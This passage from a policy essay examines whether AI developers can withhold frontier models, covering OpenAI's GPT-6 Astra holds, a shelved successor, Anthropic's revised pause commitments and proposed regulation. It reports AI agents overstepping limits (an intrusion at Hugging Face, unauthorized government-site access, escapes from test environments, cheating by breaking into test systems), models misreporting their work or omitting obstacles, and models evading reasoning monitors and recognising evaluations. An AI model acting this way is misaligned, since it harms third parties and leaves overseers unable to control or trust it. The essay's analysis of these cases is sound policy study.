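Screening customers also did not address the risk from OpenAI's own testing. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in that family, took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing its own agents, with no customer involved.

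*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, argues that the government's interventions amount to licensing in practice. That seems right about the power the government used, but under a licensing system, companies would normally also know in advance what they have to show to get a license.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "critical" threshold

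On 7 August 2026, OpenAI began its first long voluntary hold of the year. The company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cybersecurity abilities, so it expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model meets the "critical" threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

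Over the next few weeks the evidence of danger grew stronger. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. In another evaluation it found and used two unreported flaws. OpenAI released the model two days after the paper was published.

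The case for release rested on what OpenAI had done about the danger. The company had hardened the systems in which it trains models, and held back its largest training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. It also limited the strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task. Two results compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

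- OpenAI tried to trick each model into helping with forbidden cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 percent.
- OpenAI gave each model very hard security problems and left a way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but neither is conclusive. Attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals, five attempts would succeed at least once about 36 percent of the time (1 − 0.915⁵). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the refusals, so this is only a reason not to rely on the refusals alone. The perfect score in the second result is less reassuring if the model behaves differently outside a test, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,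 describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of when someone was evaluating it.

The delay therefore bought real protection, but it settled only the date and the conditions, since OpenAI had already said it would release Astra.

Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named, also played a key role in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. This goes further than any other refusal in the table, because OpenAI itself stopped using the model. Very little else about the model is public, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI kept the weights.

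### GPT-6.1 Astra, and its successor

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

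News reports differed on how final this was. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, called it a delay, while Zeff wrote that the company was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future, more capable models. Zeff's description has fit better so far. NPR also reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization, among other things.

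This is the best evidence in the record that a developer can still decline to release a finished model. OpenAI had planned to launch a product that could do more than the one it was selling, and its own researchers' objections were enough to stop the launch. The company may have welcomed the publicity, since it announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, but that would not explain why the model did badly on its tests.

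OpenAI also lost fairly little by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks and the company could go on selling it. On 26 October OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the same line. The report includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users, issues similar to the two that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model called Sol.

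OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want. This suggests OpenAI had dealt with the tendency to overstep.

The evidence on honesty is worse. In two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex, its coding product, made this much less common. Leaving out an obstacle is not necessarily lying about having done the work, so this may be milder than the fault that stopped GPT-6.1, but it is the same general kind of problem.

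Mowshowitz lists other things that had got worse, according to OpenAI's own report. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that both new models were easier to trick into forbidden behavior, so it changed what they would refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "high" threshold for helping to improve AI itself.

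OpenAI's highlights compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not directly show how it differs from GPT-6.1, the model the company shelved. GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6 in two respects, while GPT-6.2 is about as good as GPT-6 on most tests. This suggests that OpenAI mostly got back to where it had been in early September. To be released, a new model apparently had to be roughly no worse than the last released model.

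A standard like that depends on what the company has already released. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra was itself "pretty misaligned", and argued that equal scores mean losing ground because each new model is harder to test and can do more. The argument is persuasive for the monitoring results, where OpenAI's own figures got worse. It is less certain for the workplace tasks, which may measure real progress.

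### Rivals and downloadable models

The usual argument for releasing a dangerous model is that somebody else will soon release one like it. There are now estimates of how soon this happens with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one about six months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cyber ability, which has caused most of the recent delays.

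Going by Epoch AI's figure, downloadable models should have matched Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills in October or November 2026, and should match GPT-6 Astra's in March or April 2027. These dates are rough because the gap comes from test scores and may change. They do suggest that by holding a model back, one company acting alone can give defenders perhaps half a year to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool that nobody can switch off.

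A lag of half a year is useful, and Anthropic used about two months of it before offering a version of Mythos to the public. The lag also depends partly on what the leading companies do, so it isn't a fixed deadline for them. Both estimates measure how far competitors trail models that are already on sale, and competitors can learn from those models' answers. OpenAI evidently takes this seriously, because it strengthened its protections against such copying in GPT-6.2. If the leaders all held back their models, the followers would have less to copy, and the lag might grow.

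### Customers and investors

OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry in the summer of 2026. It paused some of its work in August, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI was releasing models more slowly than its rivals, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

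A new model version can be worth a lot to customers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A company that skips such an upgrade while its competitors keep improving will lose business.

Yet OpenAI delayed one model and shelved another within two months, in the middle of this competition, so commercial pressure did not make it impossible to hold a model back. The pressure may have shortened the delays, but no public evidence shows that it changed a release date.

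GPT-6.1 Astra is also an easier test than it appears. Businesses do not want to pay for an agent that misreports its work or takes actions nobody approved, so the model's safety faults were also product faults. OpenAI's commercial interest and its caution therefore favored the same decision. Skill at cyberattacks is different, because most of the harm would fall on people who are not customers. Commercial interest and caution conflicted more for Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, and both companies eventually released their models with restrictions.

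### The Pentagon asks for fewer limits

In June the government wanted fewer people to use Anthropic's models, though earlier in the year the Defense Department had wanted to do more with them. The military was already using Claude on classified networks, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to give up those two limits.

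On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department and said the agreement protected limits similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

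Relations between the company and the administration had calmed somewhat by July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the two as settling into "a fragile truce" after their quarrel over export controls, not the one over military use.

Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer can still say no to a particular use after deployment, even to a very powerful customer, but that doing so is much riskier by then. Before the military had Claude, Anthropic could have kept it out of weapons by not offering it. Afterwards, Anthropic had to defend the same limit in court against a customer that could punish it, and risk losing other government business. The military could also look for another supplier. A company that refuses controls its own participation, but it prevents the use only if the other suppliers refuse too.

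### Delay, choice or foreclosure?

Eight of the eleven models in the table reached the public in some form, and the four holds that ended in 2026 lasted about two months at most. Those holds are naturally described as delays, but several of the delays changed the terms of release. A company that can add safeguards, limit the riskiest features or drop a bad version still has real choices. Only LLaMA's developer lost the decision completely, because the model leaked.

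These decisions were about particular models, however, not their capabilities. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but seven weeks later it was selling a model more advanced than GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, the Air Force turned away from one hypersonic missile in 2023 because it preferred another. None of the eleven cases shows a developer deciding to give up a capability permanently. The closest is the model that OpenAI deactivated, but the company later released Astra with abilities it rated as critical.

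That pattern fits a mild kind of foreclosure, in which each release makes it harder to refuse the next one. It also fits the simpler explanation that these companies may never have wanted to refuse the capability, since they train models to use and sell them. Similarly, the military services often wanted a weapon before DARPA demonstrated it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require cases in which a developer had strong reasons to give up a capability for good and tried to.

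Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra come closest, but two cases are too few to settle the question. If developers permanently refused one dangerous capability in five, two cases in a row without a permanent refusal would still occur 64 percent of the time (0.8²). The cases are also hardly independent, since most of the 2026 decisions came from two competing companies that were watching each other. The latest refusal is only ten weeks old, which is too recent to show whether it will last. Congressional pressure took three years to end the anti-satellite missile program, and Golden Dome revived the idea behind Brilliant Pebbles after three decades.

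The table may also be missing the clearest refusals. A company that abandoned a model because it was too dangerous would have good reason to say nothing, since its rivals would learn from an announcement that such a model was possible.

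## Rules that could keep the deployment choice open

A developer's own staff can already use a trained model by the time the developer withholds it from customers. A rule that also keeps the choice about internal use open has to apply before training, or as soon as training ends.

### What the rules can stop

The European Union's rules apply earliest in a model's development. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to follow both the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. It cites European Commission guidelines under which a model's life begins with pretraining, the first main stage of training. A company using the template assesses serious risks from that point on. It checks the model again before using it for significant internal operations, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

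The company makes that finding itself. The Commission's powers mainly affect sales. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Its power over internal tests is less clear. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments, some lawyers argued that an exemption for research covered such work, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

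State laws in the US rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). By the time an auditor finds that a company broke its own rules, the company may have replaced the model several times.

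The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Two proposals in Congress would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

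| Rule | Status in December 2026 | When it applies | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Mostly voluntary | Any stage the company chooses | Yes, if the company enforces it |
| EU AI Act | In force | From pretraining on | Only indirectly, through fines and lost sales |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | In force, and from January 2027 | Publication of plans, and after incidents | No |
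| Illinois audit law | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Once a year | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and audits | No |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | During development | Yes, through limits on growth |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, models would improve about as much on well-specified tasks in that time as they previously did in nearly three years. For now, a company's own rules are the only American rules that could directly stop it from training a model.

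### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's scaling policy is the best test of whether such rules hold, because the company has published every version since September 2023. The first version set capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In that case, according to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

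Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) eight times. The policy's changelog lists the dates, and several of the changes came shortly before a capability they concerned emerged.

| Date | Change | What was close |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below | Claude Opus 4, the first model it released with the third level of safeguards, was less than two months away |
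| 14 May 2025 | It no longer requires third-level security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Claude Opus 4 came out about a week later |
| 24 February 2026 | It drops the promise to pause whatever its rivals do | Two weeks earlier, it had said that ruling out a threshold for AI research was becoming harder |
| 8 July 2026 | It rules out one way of crossing the threshold for AI-accelerated research | A week later its models had plausibly crossed that threshold, in METR's view |

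These dates look bad for the company, but they don't prove that it was avoiding its own rules. People learn most about a capability as it gets close, so honest corrections would cluster at the same times. Some of the reasons were technical and fairly persuasive. For example, Anthropic relaxed the rule on insiders because the danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, who were more likely to trick the public version than to get a stolen copy.

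The early promise also did some good. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons, it had the third level of safeguards ready and released the model with them. Anthropic kept the promise when it could meet the condition without stopping.

The change in February 2026 was different because it was mainly about what other developers might do and had little to do with what Anthropic had learned about its models. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a statement in which the company also cited "heightened competition"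 and a lack of effective regulation.

Critics replied that the promise was supposed to hold under exactly that pressure. One of them, in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments and expected it to do nothing from then on that would interfere much with its business plans.

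Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious, and withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. If competition is a good enough reason to drop the promise, the promise could never have been worth much in a race, and people who relied on it had reason to feel misled.

Under the current version, Anthropic commits to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that crosses its threshold for AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case and that its own safeguards are worse than theirs. The company can still pause in other circumstances.

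*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, then told them on 10 November that it had. In the report on its newest model, dated a day earlier, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not crossed it. Both statements can be true because the investor filing was about future models. Under the versions before 2026, a company past a threshold had to have the matching safeguards or stop. Now it has to stop only if its rivals are far behind or demonstrably safe.

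### Proposals to slow development

In autumn 2026 the leaders of the same companies began asking for limits on development itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in June for regulating AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with required technical testing of the most advanced models. By September he thought that was too little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

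*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Sam Altman supported more cooperation across the industry, and OpenAI had already asked for mandatory national safety requirements. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops.

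Any of these companies could have slowed down without waiting for the others. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that the proposals depended on cooperation because the companies were competing for the best model, President Trump was pushing back, and the White House did not want to lose its lead over China. OpenAI did say it would put off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety.

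On 30 November Anthropic announced steps of its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. News reports differed on what had been delayed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because only a delay in training postpones internal use.

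Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Such a wait is the most direct attempt so far to separate building a model from using it. It would give a model a small part of the delay between a missile's first successful test and its use.

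Fourteen days is short, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. Anthropic's wait is less than a fifth of that interval, while the wait it wants the law to require would take up most or all of it. A wait that long could change a company's research plans, whereas fourteen days mainly gives staff time to run more tests.

The delay in training was the bigger setback. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had also paused training, in August and again in September, so these companies can evidently stop for weeks at a time. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, though one morning's price is poor evidence of how investors would react to a longer pause.

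Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that Anthropic's announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies. Some of them thought the announcement did not go far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and believes careful developers can build AI safely. Nobody knows how long it will take to make very capable AI safe, and much of the disagreement is about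 that question.

### Conditions fixed before the demonstration

A company can set a fair condition more easily before it has a working model, because nobody yet depends on the model or earns money from it. Anthropic's history suggests that the condition will not last if the company can rewrite it as the capability approaches. Anthropic's board approved such a change in February 2026, even though its process for approving changes includes consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable.

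The British balloon trial had a firmer condition because the funder, rather than the research team, controlled the stage gate. An AI company could get some of the same protection by letting an outside body veto any weakening of its conditions, or by announcing any weakening a year before it takes effect.

The drawback is that people writing rules early know little. Anthropic's first policy would have required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without help. In 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not need them. If nobody could have changed the rule, Anthropic would have had to spend time and money on those safeguards anyway, or give up whatever it might have learned from the next model. The company has had to clarify its present threshold for AI research twice in five months, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult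 to operationalize."

### A decider independent of the builder

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide whether the company has assessed a risk adequately and can go ahead. The board and the trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block the decision.

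Publishing a review can still have an effect. Five days after METR published its review of Anthropic's summer models, the company told investors it had met the threshold. It had already warned them that it might do so soon, so the review may only have hurried the announcement.

An agency with the power to refuse approval would be stronger, which is why Amodei's comparison with aircraft is appealing. Testing an airplane before its first commercial flight is early enough because its maker has little use for it until it leaves the factory. But a developer can benefit from an AI model before releasing it, so an independent agency would also have to approve large-scale internal use, whereas the MONITOR Act requires approval at release.

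This design takes time, and the agency would depend on the company for most of its information. A regulator independent of the builder can also still be subject to politics, and might press for deployment as easily as against it. In 2026 one part of the American government withdrew Anthropic's models for 18 days, while another punished the company for refusing to drop two limits on military use.

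### Money withheld until a separate vote

Congress kept the anti-satellite missile out of service by limiting the tests it would fund, and it had to vote again every year. This puts the burden on the people who want to go ahead, because the program ends without a vote. Inaction can then stop a program, as it stopped many Pentagon technologies.

AI companies raise their own money, so no legislature has that kind of control over them. The nearest equivalent would be a board or group of investors that released computing power for each large training run only after seeing the results of the last one. It would have to vote before training, because a trained model costs little to start using. OpenAI did something similar informally when it held back its largest training run until late August.

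An AI company would lose less than a weapons program does when funding stops, but it would still pay for expensive computers that sat partly idle, and it would fall behind any rival whose investors scrutinized it less. Investors are also an odd choice to guard the deployment decision, because they gain from deployment, so their vote might be a formality.

### Agreement with rivals before a test

An agreement addresses the main drawback of the other three designs, which is losing ground to rivals. It works best while nobody has the capability, which was the idea behind the 1952 proposal to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test. But a training run is harder to detect from a distance than a nuclear explosion, and a company cannot easily tell what a rival's staff do with a finished model, so on-site evaluators may be as important to the agreement as to the evaluation itself.

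Anthropic's conditional commitments are a weak substitute. One of them applies only if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can contain the risk. If there are three such competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, the condition would hold only about half the time (0.8³). If every company waits for such evidence about the others, they may all continue even though each would prefer to stop.

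A real agreement would also postpone whatever good the models could do. Amodei cites his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later as a reason for urgency. A pause of several years could likewise make treatments arrive too late for many people. And if one party cheated, the others would have given up their lead for nothing.

The best time to agree on rules for AI-accelerated research has probably passed, since Anthropic says it has met one part of its threshold. The other part is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. No company has said it has such a model, so companies that agreed to rules now would still be giving up something none of them has.
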